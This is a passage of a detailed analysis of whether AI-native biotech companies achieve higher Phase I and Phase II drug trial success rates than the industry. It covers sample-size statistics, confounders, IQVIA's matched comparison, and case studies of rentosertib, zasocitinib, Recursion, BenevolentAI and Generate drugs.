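Unlike 40%, 45% is above every baseline in the table. The increase may not mean that AI-native biotechs have pulled ahead since 2023, because a single additional success could account for it. If an eleventh drug had joined the original ten and succeeded, the rate would have become 5 out of 11, which rounds to 45%. Eleven is the smallest number of programs that can produce that figure, and the next is 20, with nine successes.

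The actual number is probably higher than 11. The pipeline was growing fast up to 2023, so a fair number of new drugs should have finished Phase II by late 2026, with fewer of them repurposed. If so, the 45% would be better evidence about modern AI methods than the 40% was. But this is a guess about the publisher's method. The publisher could also have reused old results, as PitchBook did, or compiled a new list of companies that overlaps little with Jayatunga's.

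Analysts who draw up a new list of AI-native biotechs in 2026 will tend to miss companies that have closed. A small company with one main drug may well close after a failed Phase II trial, and leaving the company off the list also leaves out that failure. BIO's study is less exposed to this problem because Biomedtracker's staff recorded programs as they progressed. In a small sample, a few missing failures can raise the success rate considerably. For example, if nine of 24 programs succeeded, the true rate would be 38%, but an analyst who missed four failures at closed companies would calculate 45%.

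The definition of success could matter just as much. If the November report excluded programs stopped for business reasons, and two of the ten drugs from 2023 were among them, the old results alone would give 50%, and a rate of 45% would mean that the newer drugs had done worse. If the report counted every stopped program, as BIO did, 45% would be a real improvement on 40%, at least for the drugs in the sample.

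To tell these cases apart, analysts would need the list of programs, with each one's outcome, end date and reason for ending. They could then recalculate the 45% by BIO's rules in an afternoon.

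## Whether the difference could be chance or a difference in the drugs compared

Even if analysts counted both groups by the same rules, AI-native biotechs could reach a 45% Phase II success rate without any help from AI. A small number of programs can do well by chance. Their drugs might also have been more likely to succeed in Phase II than the industry's, for reasons unrelated to how they were discovered.

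### What ten or twenty programs can show

The true Phase II success rate of AI-native biotechs is the share of programs that would succeed if the companies could run thousands of similar ones. Analysts can only estimate it from the programs that have finished, and the fewer there are, the further the estimate is likely to be from the true rate.

A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. If an analyst calculates many such intervals, at least 95% of them will contain the true rate. For the four successes in ten drugs that Jayatunga and colleagues counted, the interval runs from about 12% to 74%. If the true rate were 12%, four or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 74%, four or fewer would be just as rare. Both the industry's 29% and a rate of 60% are well inside this range.

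We can also ask how often ten ordinary drugs would do this well. If each has a 29% chance of success, the chances of zero, one, two and three successes are 3.3%, 13.3%, 24.4% and 26.6%. Subtracting them from 1 gives the chance of four or more:

$$P(X \ge 4) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.29^k \times 0.71^{10-k} \approx 0.32$$

Ten drugs with no advantage would match the 2024 result about one time in three. The number of programs behind the 45% is unknown, so every row below except the first is illustrative.

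| Successes | Observed rate | 95% range for the true rate | Chance of doing at least this well if the true rate is 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | 32% |
| 5 of 11 | 45% | 17–77% | 19% |
| 9 of 20 | 45% | 23–68% | 9% |
| 18 of 40 | 45% | 29–62% | 2% |
| 30 of 67 | 45% | 33–57% | 0.5% |

By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. An observed success rate of 45% differs significantly from 29% with around 40 programs. With fewer, it is weak evidence about which of the two is the true rate. Four successes in ten are only about 1.25 times as likely if the true rate is 45% as if it is 29%. Nine in 20 are about three times as likely, which is only suggestive.

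These calculations also treat every program as independent, which overstates how much evidence there is. If a company tests one pill in two diseases, both trials may fail for the same reason, such as too little of the drug reaching the tissue. Suppose 20 programs came from ten drugs, each tested in two diseases, and the paired results had a correlation of 0.5. They would carry about as much information as 13 independent programs, so the correct interval would be wider than the one in the table.

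### How many programs would be enough

A study should be large enough to have a good chance of detecting a real difference. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which they call 80% power. The standard formula for comparing a group with a fixed benchmark is:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of completed programs, *p*₀ is the benchmark of 0.29 and *p*₁ is the assumed true rate of 0.45. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The top of the fraction is about 1.31 and the bottom is 0.16. Squaring the fraction gives an *n* of about 67.

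If AI-native companies had a true success rate of 45%, a study of 40 of their programs would still often miss the advantage. The result would be significant with 18 successes, but the companies would get that many only a little over half the time. With 20 programs, they would need 11 successes and would get that many about one time in four. A small study that finds no significant advantage is therefore weak evidence against AI.

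The number of programs required rises quickly as the gap between success rates shrinks. Distinguishing a 45% rate from the FDA's typical figure of 33% would take about 125 programs, and distinguishing 40% from 29% would take about 140. Jayatunga's team found only ten drugs that had completed Phase II by the end of 2023, so a total of 67 by November 2026 would have been a steep rise.

Chance is a much poorer explanation for the Phase I results, where 21 of 24 drugs succeeded. Wright and colleagues list the industry's current Phase I success rate as 52%. At that rate, a group of 24 drugs would do this well less than once in 3,000 tries. Even at 65%, the top of their industry range, it would happen about once in 75 tries.

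Even if a result is too good to be chance, AI may have contributed little to it. Many of the early drugs were repurposed, so doctors often already knew a safe dose. Such drugs should pass Phase I easily, whether AI or a person proposed the new use.

### Easier diseases, proven targets and bought-in drugs

Phase II success rates vary considerably by disease. Cancer drugs generally fail more often than drugs for blood disorders. Suppose half of all programs succeed in an easy group of diseases and 20% succeed in a hard group. If the industry runs 30% of its programs in the easy group, its overall success rate is 29%. AI-native biotechs that run 60% of their programs in the easy group would have a rate of 38%, even if their drugs were no better than anyone else's. That would account for nine of the 16 percentage points between 29% and 45%. If AI-native biotechs instead favor hard diseases, comparing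 overall rates would understate any real advantage they have.

The choice of target probably matters at least as much. Once one company's drug has shown that blocking a protein helps patients, much of what Phase II tests is already known for the next drug against that protein. Zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill closest to approval, blocks the protein TYK2, as does deucravacitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA approved in 2022. Zasocitinib may well be the better molecule, but its success in Phase II is not much evidence that AI can choose targets. Conversely, AI-native biotechs that pursue mainly novel targets could have an ordinary Phase II success rate even if they were choosing targets unusually well.

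Whether analysts should correct for this depends on why the company chose its target, which few companies publish. If the company picked a proven target simply because it wanted a safer project, the resulting success has nothing to do with AI, and analysts should make the correction. But if a model sifted weak genetic evidence and led the company to a better-supported target, the correction would remove part of what AI contributed.

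Some AI-native biotechs also license drugs from other companies. A buyer can look at early human data and choose a drug that already seems to work, which would raise the buyer's success rate. But the seller usually knows the drug better than the buyer, and may be selling because it has doubts. Either way, a licensed drug's trial result is evidence of the company's skill as a buyer and little evidence of how well its molecule generators work.

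### Company size, money and timing

AI-native biotechs are mostly small, while the BIO study's 29% is an average over companies of every size. According to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026), small companies ("emerging biopharma") started 68% of all clinical trials in 2025, up from 56% in 2019. A small company may run a less thorough trial because it can't afford a large one. It may also be more reluctant to give up on a drug, especially if it has no other.

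Differences in funding also complicate the comparison. In 2024, AI-native biotechs raised funds at a median valuation of $78 million, against $40 million for the broader industry, according to PitchBook data in Fierce Biotech's *AI may be the key to reigniting VC interest in biotech*. A richer company can enroll more patients and test more doses, so it is less likely to miss a modest benefit. That could raise the AI group's success rate by several points even with the same drugs. But the advantage is uneven. BioCentury's *AI biotechs punched above their weight in 1H26 venture megarounds* (2026) reports that AI companies were three times as likely as others to raise more than $200 million in a round in the first half of 2026, but their median round was smaller than their peers'. If the few rich companies complete most of the Phase II programs, the group's average success rate mainly reflects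 their results.

Funding also affects which companies remain in the sample. Venture investors made more than 40 deals with AI drug companies in 2021, worth about $1.8 billion, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). In 2025 they had made fewer than 20 by September, worth about half as much. Some companies very probably closed as a result. Leaving out their failed drugs would make the success rate too high, but counting every drug they stopped as a failure could make it too low, because some of those drugs were probably still promising.

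The period matters too, because BIO's programs ended between 2011 and 2020 and most of the AI group's ended later. Drug development has changed since then, and IQVIA reports that newer kinds of treatment made up a third of cancer trial starts in 2025, up from 11% in 2016. Success rates also change from year to year. The IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* reports that a higher Phase III success rate made drug development more productive in 2024, but the improvement did not last through 2025.

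The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) also reports that the interval between trials grew by three months in 2025. A longer interval tends to lower the measured success rate of any recent group, because successes take longer to register than failures. In older groups like BIO's, nearly all of the successes have already been recorded.

### The company marks its own work

The company developing a drug decides whether its Phase II results are good enough to continue. Regulators can stop it from starting Phase III, for example because the drug looks too dangerous, but no outside body certifies that a drug has passed Phase II. A success rate based on how many drugs advance to Phase III therefore partly reflects companies' optimism and available cash.

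AI-native biotechs have an unusual reason to interpret trial results optimistically. Investors value them partly for their software, so a company that drops its leading drug also casts doubt on the software's other candidates. It may prefer to look for a subgroup of patients who seemed to benefit and start a larger trial in them. A company whose software supplies plenty of other candidates could instead be stricter about which drugs it continues, and its success rate would fall even though it was making better decisions.

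Phase III results should eventually show which of these is more common. If AI-native biotechs take weak drugs forward, more of their drugs will fail in Phase III. It would also help to count a Phase II trial as a success only if it met its main efficacy endpoint, since that depends less on what the company decides afterwards, although the company still chooses the endpoint.

### Comparing AI programs with similar companies

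In March 2026, the IQVIA Institute compared AI-enabled and conventional programs from the same recent years at emerging biopharma companies of similar size. Company size and period are therefore much less likely to explain any difference than in a comparison with BIO's 29%.

Over the most recent three-year window, 75% of the AI-enabled programs succeeded in Phase I. Alex Roland, who directs drug development research at IQVIA, called this a "substantial advantage" over the comparison group. In Phase II, the AI-enabled programs were "on par" with their peers, and Phase III had too few results to analyze. The public summary of the Institute's report mentions "increased success rates among AI-driven programs" without naming a phase, so a reader could easily assume the increase extends to Phase II.

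Neither Roland's article nor the summary gives the peers' success rate in either phase, or the number of programs in either group. Roland says the AI group is relatively small because the Institute included only programs whose use of AI it could verify. Verification makes the label more reliable than one based on companies' own claims, but the smaller group leaves more room for chance. If the 75% came from 15 successes in 20 programs, the 95% interval would run from 51% to 91%. Roland also cautions that success rates across the whole industry have not changed from the year before, which isn't surprising if AI-enabled programs are still a small share of the total.

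Most of the programs used AI to design a molecule, usually against a known target. Fewer used it to find the target, a handful did both, and some used it to choose the disease or the patients. We would expect such a group to show a clear advantage in Phase I and at most a modest one in Phase II, where the choice of target matters more.

Roland still sees the Phase II result as good news. If AI only helped more poor drugs get through Phase I, the AI group would have a lower Phase II success rate than its peers. Suppose 100 conventional drugs enter trials, 52 pass Phase I and 29% of those pass Phase II, so about 15 reach Phase III. If 75 of 100 AI drugs pass Phase I and the same 29% pass Phase II, about 22 reach Phase III. That is about 44% more drugs, without any advantage in Phase II. The rates for conventional drugs come from BIO rather than IQVIA's comparison group, but the reasoning holds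 as long as AI and conventional drugs really do have similar Phase II rates.

Drugs can be "on par" with their peers in one comparison and well ahead in another. Suppose the Phase II success rate in recent years was 40% at similar companies and 45% for AI-enabled programs. In a small sample, an analyst could fairly call these on par, while a publisher using BIO's baseline of 29% would report a gap of 16 points, 11 of which would come from the choice of baseline. If IQVIA's peers were instead at about 29%, the AI-enabled programs in its comparison were probably near 29% too, and the 45% would have to reflect a different set of companies, a different definition of success, or luck.

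### Whether the effect is real

The evidence for an effect is strongest in Phase I, where the advantage appears in two datasets that overlap only partly, if at all, and one of them compares companies of similar size. Jayatunga and colleagues take their Phase I results as evidence that AI is very good at producing molecules with drug-like properties. The repurposed drugs in their sample weaken that argument, but IQVIA's more recent group is mostly programs in which AI designed the molecule, so repurposed drugs are unlikely to explain its 75% success rate.

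Better molecules should also help somewhat in Phase II, for instance because patients can tolerate a higher dose. Supporters can add that the first AI-discovered drugs to finish Phase II came from older methods, so drugs from current models might do better.

The one comparison with similar companies finds no Phase II advantage. According to IntuitionLabs, a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper on rentosertib, Insilico's drug for lung scarring, includes a similar caution that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as others. This is probably not independent evidence, since so few programs had been completed that it must have been based on many of the same results as Jayatunga's paper. The caution is still notable because the paper is about one of the best-known AI-discovered drugs.

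Defenders usually say it is too early to judge, and statistically they are right, because a sample of 20 programs would usually fail to show even a 16-point advantage. But researchers writing in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* point out that many of AI's proponents promised to shorten development considerably, Primack and Rychlewski report. By that standard, more drugs should have got through Phase II by now, and investors, who funded the technology for its speed, have less reason to be patient. The few drugs that finish could still have a high success rate, so this criticism bears more on the promises than on the 45%.

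The Phase I advantage is probably real, though some of it may come from choosing easier projects. AI probably doesn't account for the full 16-point gap in Phase II. A small effect, perhaps a few percentage points, would fit both IQVIA's finding and what we know about the models, but so would no effect.

### A study that could settle the question

In principle, the cleanest test would be an experiment in which a large drug company randomly assigned half of a list of targets to teams that use AI and half to teams that don't, then followed the resulting drugs through Phase II. Randomization would tend to make the two groups similar in disease, target and other respects. But the experiment would test AI only in designing molecules, because the company would have chosen the targets beforehand. It would also take most of a decade, and few companies would agree to keep their chemists from using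 helpful software for that long. No single company completes enough Phase II programs for a reliable comparison.

A more practical study would register programs as they enter Phase II, before anyone knows the results. Reviewers would first use a written definition and company documents to decide which programs are AI-enabled, and record whether AI helped with the target, the molecule, the choice of patients or some combination. Classifying programs at this stage would also settle disputed cases like zasocitinib early. A single such drug matters in a small sample. If nine of 20 programs succeeded and reviewers removed one success, the rate would fall from 45% to 42%. Every registered program would stay in the study, even if its company later closed or changed how it described itself.

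The researchers would then match each AI-enabled program with several conventional ones that entered Phase II in the same year. Matched programs should be similar in disease, type of drug, company size and funding, and whether the company licensed the drug from someone else. They should also be similar in how well proven the target was, with separate categories for targets of approved drugs, targets with some success in human trials, and new ones. Since AI might have led a company to a better-supported target, the researchers should publish the results both with and without matching on how well proven the target was.

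The main outcome should be whether the drug met its main efficacy endpoint in a trial with a comparison group. People who don't know which programs used AI should judge this, and the researchers should publish the rules for judging before the first result arrives. A second outcome could be the number of programs that enter Phase III within, say, three years of completing Phase II. The researchers should also follow these drugs through Phase III to check whether companies had taken weak ones forward.

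Such a study would need more than 67 AI-enabled programs, because that number assumes the benchmark success rate is known exactly. Matching each AI-enabled program with one conventional program would require about 142 of each for the same statistical power. Conventional programs are plentiful, so researchers could match five to each AI-enabled program, which would reduce the requirement to about 83 AI-enabled programs and 415 conventional ones. They would need somewhat more to allow for programs that never report a result, and many more to compare different uses of AI. Even if enough programs entered Phase II over the next few years, the main results would probably not arrive until the early 2030s.

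Researchers could run a rougher version of this study now. Commercial databases and archived company websites show which programs were in Phase II on a past date, such as the start of 2022. Using those lists would keep companies that have since closed in the sample, and most of the trials should have finished. The sample would probably be too small to detect a modest advantage, but it could show how much of the 16-point gap remains when comparing AI-native biotechs with similar companies in the same years.

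## What trials of individual AI-discovered drugs have shown

So far, few drugs have had both a large contribution from AI and convincing trial results. Both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, Insilico's drug for lung scarring, came from AI, but the evidence that it works is from a few dozen patients. Zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill, has excellent results in more than 1,800 patients, but the case for calling it an AI drug is weak. Trials of individual drugs can't show how often AI-native biotechs succeed.

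### Rentosertib: a target and a molecule from AI

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) slowly fills the lungs with scar tissue. Half of patients die within roughly two to four years of diagnosis, and the approved drugs only slow the damage. Rentosertib is a pill that blocks TNIK, an enzyme involved in several of the signaling pathways that lead to scarring.

Insilico's target-finding software, PandaOmics, picked TNIK at the end of 2019. In July, Insilico Medicine (2026) said the software had combined measurements from scarred tissue with maps of how proteins interact, scientific papers, patents and a score for relevance to aging. TNIK came first in a ranking of kinases, a large family of enzymes that chemists know how to block, so people had apparently narrowed the search before the software picked TNIK. TNIK was still an unusual choice because existing IPF drugs act on a different group of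 kinases.

The molecule came from a second program, Chemistry42. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, researchers first worked out the structure of the part of TNIK where the drug would attach. The software then generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds there, with a water-repelling part to fill a deep pocket nearby. The discovery paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that the team took roughly 18 months to get from target to preclinical candidate. The team then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

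Rentosertib became well known through a Phase IIa (small, early Phase II) trial that Zuojun Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. The trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. For 12 weeks, 17 patients took a placebo and three groups of 18 took rentosertib at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Patients could stay on their usual IPF medicines.

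The main endpoint was safety. As a secondary measure, the investigators tracked lung function by forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Patients on 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 mL on average, while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL. A gain is striking because lung function normally only falls in this disease. Patients on placebo in the Phase III trials of nintedanib, one of the approved drugs, lost a little over 200 mL in a year.

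But the averages are very uncertain because each group had only 17 or 18 patients. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the change is 10.9 to 185.9 mL in the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 mL in the placebo group. Combining the two gives a rough range of −10 to 250 mL for the difference between the groups, which just includes zero. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three drug groups, and the best result among several small groups is usually partly luck. The investigators describe a dose-dependent trend, but two of the three groups took the same total of 60 mg a day, so the trial tested only two daily totals besides placebo.

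When Insilico first announced these results in November 2024, it reported a loss of 62.3 mL in the placebo group, about three times the figure in the paper. A different way of handling missing measurements could explain the difference, because two or three patients can change the average substantially in a group of 17.

Insilico reported that side effects were about as common on the drug as on placebo. At least one adverse event occurred in 15 of the 18 patients on 60 mg and 12 of the 17 on placebo. Patients who stopped treatment because of side effects mostly had liver problems or diarrhea, and some patients on the drug had low potassium. Only a very large difference in safety would show up in groups this small, so the liver problems are worth monitoring in the next trial.

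Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient had received a dose in GENESIS-IPF-3, its Phase III trial of rentosertib. The company plans to enroll 320 patients at 47 centers in China and compare the drug, taken once a day, with placebo over 52 weeks. If half of the patients take rentosertib, that group will be about nine times as large as the 60 mg group in Phase IIa, which should cut the chance error in its average to about a third of what it was in Phase IIa. A full year also gives the placebo group time to lose a substantial amount of lung function, so the effect of a drug that slows the disease should be clear.

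*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that Insilico expects to enroll the last patient in November 2028, see initial results by December 2029 and possibly win approval in September 2030. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial if all goes well, which puts the company's date at the slow end of that range. The approval would presumably come from China's regulator, since all the trial centers are in China. The FDA would probably want evidence from other countries too.

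On this timetable, rentosertib would take almost 11 years from choice of target to approval, and AI sped up only the first year and a half. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that "you're moving with the speed of traffic" once a drug enters trials.

### Zasocitinib: a better molecule for a known target

In psoriasis, an overactive immune system produces thick, scaly patches of skin. Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on some of the immune signals that cause these patches. The biotech Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug, and the Japanese company Takeda bought it and ran the late-stage trials.

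*Once-Daily Pill Zasocitinib Clears Psoriasis at Toughest Sites* (Atta, 2026) reports that the two main Phase III trials of zasocitinib had 693 and 1,108 patients. Patients took zasocitinib, a placebo or the older pill apremilast, without knowing which. The two main endpoints, measured at week 16, were the share of patients whose skin a doctor rated clear or almost clear and the share whose score on a standard psoriasis index had improved by at least 75%. Zasocitinib met both. Practical Dermatology gives response rates for the second endpoint of 75.7% and 71.4% in the two trials, against about 12% on placebo.

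| Share of patients at week 16 | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | 69–71% | 30–32% | 11–13% |
| Index improved by at least 90% | 52–61% | 16–17% | 4–5% |
| Completely clear skin | 25–33% | under 5% | under 1% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain gaps like these in trials of this size. More than 90% of patients who responded were still responding at week 60. In Phase II, about a third of patients had clear skin by week 12, so the earlier result held up reasonably well.

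A third trial compared zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib, the TYK2 blocker that Bristol Myers Squibb sells as Sotyktu. At week 16, 35% of patients on zasocitinib and 14% of those on Sotyktu had completely clear skin, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). This may be the most informative trial of any AI-discovered drug, because both drugs block the same enzyme at the same site. The difference in results must therefore come from the molecule or its dose rather than the target.

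Dose could explain much of the gap. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, Graham Heap, who leads the program at Takeda, described how the company's researchers tested both drugs in blood from healthy volunteers and used models to estimate their effect at the doses patients take. They estimated that zasocitinib blocks 91% of TYK2 activity over a day and Sotyktu 24%. A higher dose of Sotyktu might close some of the gap. But zasocitinib also binds TYK2 about 1.7 million times as strongly as it binds JAK1, a related enzyme that the drug should not affect, compared with 87 times for Sotyktu. That high selectivity may let doctors use a dose that blocks TYK2 almost completely.

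Zasocitinib caused more side effects than either comparator in the two main trials. By week 16, 62.1% of patients taking it had at least one adverse event, against 50.5% on apremilast and 46.9% on placebo. Most of the common events were mild, such as colds and acne. Serious events affected 3% of patients on zasocitinib, 1.5% on apremilast and under 1% on placebo. Takeda says there were no new safety signals compared with Phase II. The FDA is giving the application a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027.

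Takeda is also testing zasocitinib in psoriatic arthritis, Crohn's disease, ulcerative colitis, vitiligo and hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease. An analyst who counts programs could therefore record six results from one molecule.

### Whether zasocitinib is an AI drug

Nimbus chose the enzyme TYK2 as a target in 2011 because genetic evidence already tied it to immune diseases, researchers had suitable protein structures, and it suited the software of Schrödinger, which co-founded Nimbus. *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, an article in Schrödinger's magazine *Extrapolations*, reports that the team first designed molecules for the enzyme's active site. That site is nearly identical in TYK2 and its three closest relatives, so drugs that fit one tend to block them all. The team had found a fairly selective candidate when Bristol Myers Squibb published evidence that a drug could shut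 down TYK2 from a different site. The team then abandoned its candidate and began designing molecules for that site.

People and published research therefore supplied both the target and the site. The computers' job was to find the molecule, mostly with a method called free energy perturbation. Chemists start with a molecule that binds and propose a small change, such as swapping one group of atoms for another. The software simulates this change gradually, once with the molecule in the protein's pocket and once with it in water, and calculates the energy each change takes:

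$$\Delta\Delta G = \Delta G_{\text{pocket}} - \Delta G_{\text{water}}$$

If the result is negative, the new molecule should bind more tightly. At body temperature, a difference of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole means roughly ten times tighter binding. The software calculates the forces between atoms from physics equations with fitted constants, so unlike the co-folding models, it doesn't need thousands of examples of molecules that bind. The team assessed more than 13,000 compounds this way, and says doing the same by experiment would have taken over five years.

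In its account, Schrödinger calls all of this "physics-based" and doesn't mention AI. Heap, at Takeda, calls it "AI assisted design". AIAIAI.FYI describes the method as physics-based simulation combined with machine learning, and reports that Peter Tummino, who heads research at Nimbus, would not call zasocitinib, which dates from 2020, the first AI-approved drug. However, he told Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) that Nimbus combines its physics-based engine with AI and machine learning. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) describes Nimbus's progression from physics-based design to machine learning and then to coding agents and scientific assistants, much of which came too late to be used for zasocitinib.

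Zasocitinib can arguably be called AI-discovered, since machine learning played some part and "AI" has never had a strict meaning in drug discovery. Simulation and machine learning also serve the same purpose here, which is to help chemists choose which molecules to make. If zasocitinib is a better drug than Sotyktu because a computer searched through 13,000 compounds, that is encouraging for anyone whose software can search through more.

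Nimbus's position is nevertheless more convincing, because the company knows what its chemists did and is turning down a title that would be good publicity. Zasocitinib is strong evidence that computation can produce a better molecule for a proven target, but weak evidence about machine learning. Some headlines will probably still call it the first AI drug if the FDA approves it in March.

### Recursion's two old compounds

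Recursion, which screens images of cells, has had one clear disappointment and one promising result. Both involved existing compounds, so AI contributed only the idea of trying each in a new disease.

REC-994 was developed to treat cerebral cavernous malformations, clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain that can cause seizures and strokes. The idea came from screening images of blood-vessel cells at the University of Utah, before Recursion existed. Recursion later ran a Phase II trial in which 62 patients took one of two doses or placebo for a year.

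Public accounts of this trial conflict because they describe different stages of it. In September 2024, Recursion announced that the trial had met its main endpoint, safety. Brain scans also suggested that lesions were shrinking in patients on the higher dose, though neither patients nor their doctors reported an improvement. In May 2025, Recursion dropped the drug because longer follow-up had not confirmed the trend on the scans.

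The more promising drug is REC-4881, which Takeda originally developed for cancer. Recursion is testing it in familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease that fills the colon with polyps and almost always leads to cancer if surgeons don't remove the colon. In December 2025, the company reported that total polyp burden had fallen by a median of 43% after 12 weeks of treatment in 12 patients it could assess. Twelve weeks after treatment ended, the median reduction from the start of the trial was 53%.

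Polyps in these patients rarely shrink that much on their own, so the drug probably has some effect. But the trial has no placebo group, and everyone involved knew the patients were on the drug. Recursion compared their results with records of untreated patients, who may differ in other ways. It is also unclear how far a smaller burden of polyps would delay surgery or prevent cancer, which is what patients care about. Rashes, a common side effect of this class of drug, could also matter because people might have to take it for decades. After the results, Recursion planned to ask the FDA what evidence approval would require.

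REC-994 is a reason for caution about REC-4881. Both drugs began with a plausible idea from cell images and an encouraging change in a measurement, but the change seen with REC-994 disappeared with longer follow-up. REC-4881 has shown a larger effect, but in a smaller trial.

### Failures, and a success with someone else's drug

BenevolentAI, a London company, used its software to search scientific literature and other data for new drug targets. One result was BEN-2293, an eczema ointment that blocks a group of receptors involved in itch and inflammation. In its Phase IIa trial, 91 patients applied either the drug or a placebo ointment for four weeks. In April 2023, the company announced that the drug was safe but did not reduce itch or inflammation significantly more than the placebo.

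The trial most likely failed because blocking these receptors doesn't help much in eczema. Too little of the drug may also have got through the skin, though an ointment is applied directly to the affected area. BenevolentAI soon cut about half of its staff and left the stock market in 2025, so an analyst listing AI-native biotechs in 2026 could easily miss the company and its failed trial.

VRG50635, Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, also had a target that AI had identified. Bilodeau reports that it never got past an early trial. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, had a well-known target, but the British company Exscientia used AI to design the molecule with Sumitomo Pharma. In 2020 the two companies presented it as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Sumitomo dropped it after Phase I because it had not met the company's criteria, so AI-designed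 molecules don't always pass even Phase I, the phase in which they do best.

BenevolentAI's software also helped produce one of the field's clearest successes. In early 2020, the company's researchers used it to search for approved drugs that might treat COVID-19 and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis pill from Eli Lilly. In RECOVERY, a British trial of 8,156 hospital patients, 12% of those who received baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who received only usual care. The FDA approved this use in May 2022.

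The FDA has yet to approve an AI-discovered drug. Baricitinib does not count, because chemists had found the molecule years earlier without AI. However, Jayatunga and colleagues included old drugs with AI-proposed new uses among their AI-discovered drugs. By that definition, the FDA has already approved one, and baricitinib would be a better example than most because its benefit was fewer deaths.

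### An antibody designed for fewer injections

The American company Generate:Biomedicines is testing the antibody GB-0895 in severe asthma. The antibody blocks TSLP, a protein that triggers inflammation in the airways. TSLP is a proven target, because the FDA approved another antibody against it, tezepelumab, in 2021. Patients inject tezepelumab every four weeks, while GB-0895 should need one injection every six months. Generate says it used AI to make the antibody bind TSLP very tightly and stay in the body longer.

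The two Phase III trials should enroll 786 people each. The first patient received a dose in January 2026, and main results are expected between late 2028 and early 2029, according to the trial registry. The main risk is probably that a single injection won't control asthma for six months. Success would show that AI can help make a known treatment more convenient, which would benefit patients considerably but would be little evidence that AI can help find new ones.

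GB-0895 started Phase III eight months before rentosertib, although Insilico described its rentosertib trial as the world's first Phase III of a "generative AI-driven innovative drug". That description is correct only if the term excludes AI-optimized antibodies against known targets. Generate appears to have taken GB-0895 straight from Phase I to Phase III, in which case the drug won't count toward Phase II success rates.

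### What an average over these drugs would hide

Rentosertib, zasocitinib, REC-994 and BEN-2293 have all finished a Phase II trial, and their companies have decided what to do next. All four met their main endpoint, a success rate of 100%, though for three of them that endpoint was safety. Two went on to Phase III, a rate of 50%. Without zasocitinib, whose status as an AI-discovered drug is disputed, that rate would be one in three. These four are well-known cases rather than a fair sample, so none of the three rates can be used to estimate how AI-native biotechs perform.

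A success rate also gives the same weight to very different evidence. Rentosertib counts as one success because Insilico decided to continue after a promising result in 18 patients. Zasocitinib also counts as one success, though its Phase II result has since held up in two large trials.

The cases also differ in how well proven the target was. Zasocitinib and GB-0895, two of the three drugs that have reached Phase III, act on targets that other companies' drugs had already proven or would soon prove. BEN-2293, VRG50635 and REC-994 depended on newer ideas about the disease, and all three failed. Baricitinib in COVID-19 and DSP-1181 are exceptions, and a handful of drugs can't establish a pattern. Still, the overall split is what one would expect if AI is better at designing molecules than at choosing targets.

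Rentosertib is the main test of that explanation, because it is the only Phase III drug discussed here whose target came from AI. Success would show that AI can find a good target that most researchers had overlooked, though one drug can't show that AI chooses targets well in general. If rentosertib fails, the case for AI-chosen targets will lose its best example. Results are unlikely before late 2029.

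| Drug and disease | Role of AI | Latest phase | Result so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Disputed: mostly physics-based design, known target | Phase III complete | Clear or almost clear skin in about 70%, against 11–13% on placebo | FDA decision due in mid-March 2027 |
| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Target and molecule | Phase III | In Phase IIa, FVC rose 98.4 mL on the top once-daily dose and fell 20.3 mL on placebo | First Phase III dose in September 2026 |
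| GB-0895, severe asthma | Optimized antibody, known target | Phase III | No Phase III results yet | Main results expected in late 2028 to early 2029 |
| REC-4881, inherited colon polyps | New use for an existing compound | Phase II | Median 43% fall in polyp burden in 12 patients, no placebo group | Results reported in December 2025 |
| REC-994, brain blood-vessel lesions | New use for an existing compound | Phase II | Met safety endpoint, early trend on scans did not last | Dropped in May 2025 |
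| BEN-2293, eczema | Target | Phase IIa | Safe, but no significant effect on itch or inflammation | Failed in April 2023 |
| VRG50635, ALS | Target | Early trial | Did not advance | Stopped |
| DSP-1181, obsessive-compulsive disorder | Molecule, known target | Phase I | Did not meet the company's criteria | Dropped |

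## What a higher Phase II success rate would change

If the true Phase II success rate of AI-native biotechs were 45%, more than half of their drugs would still fail in Phase II, and others would fail later. The value of the improvement depends largely on how the additional drugs that reach Phase III perform there.

### The odds from Phase I to approval

To find a drug's likelihood of approval when it enters Phase I, analysts multiply the success rates of every remaining stage:

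$$L = p_{\text{I}} \times p_{\text{II}} \times p_{\text{III}} \times p_{\text{review}}$$

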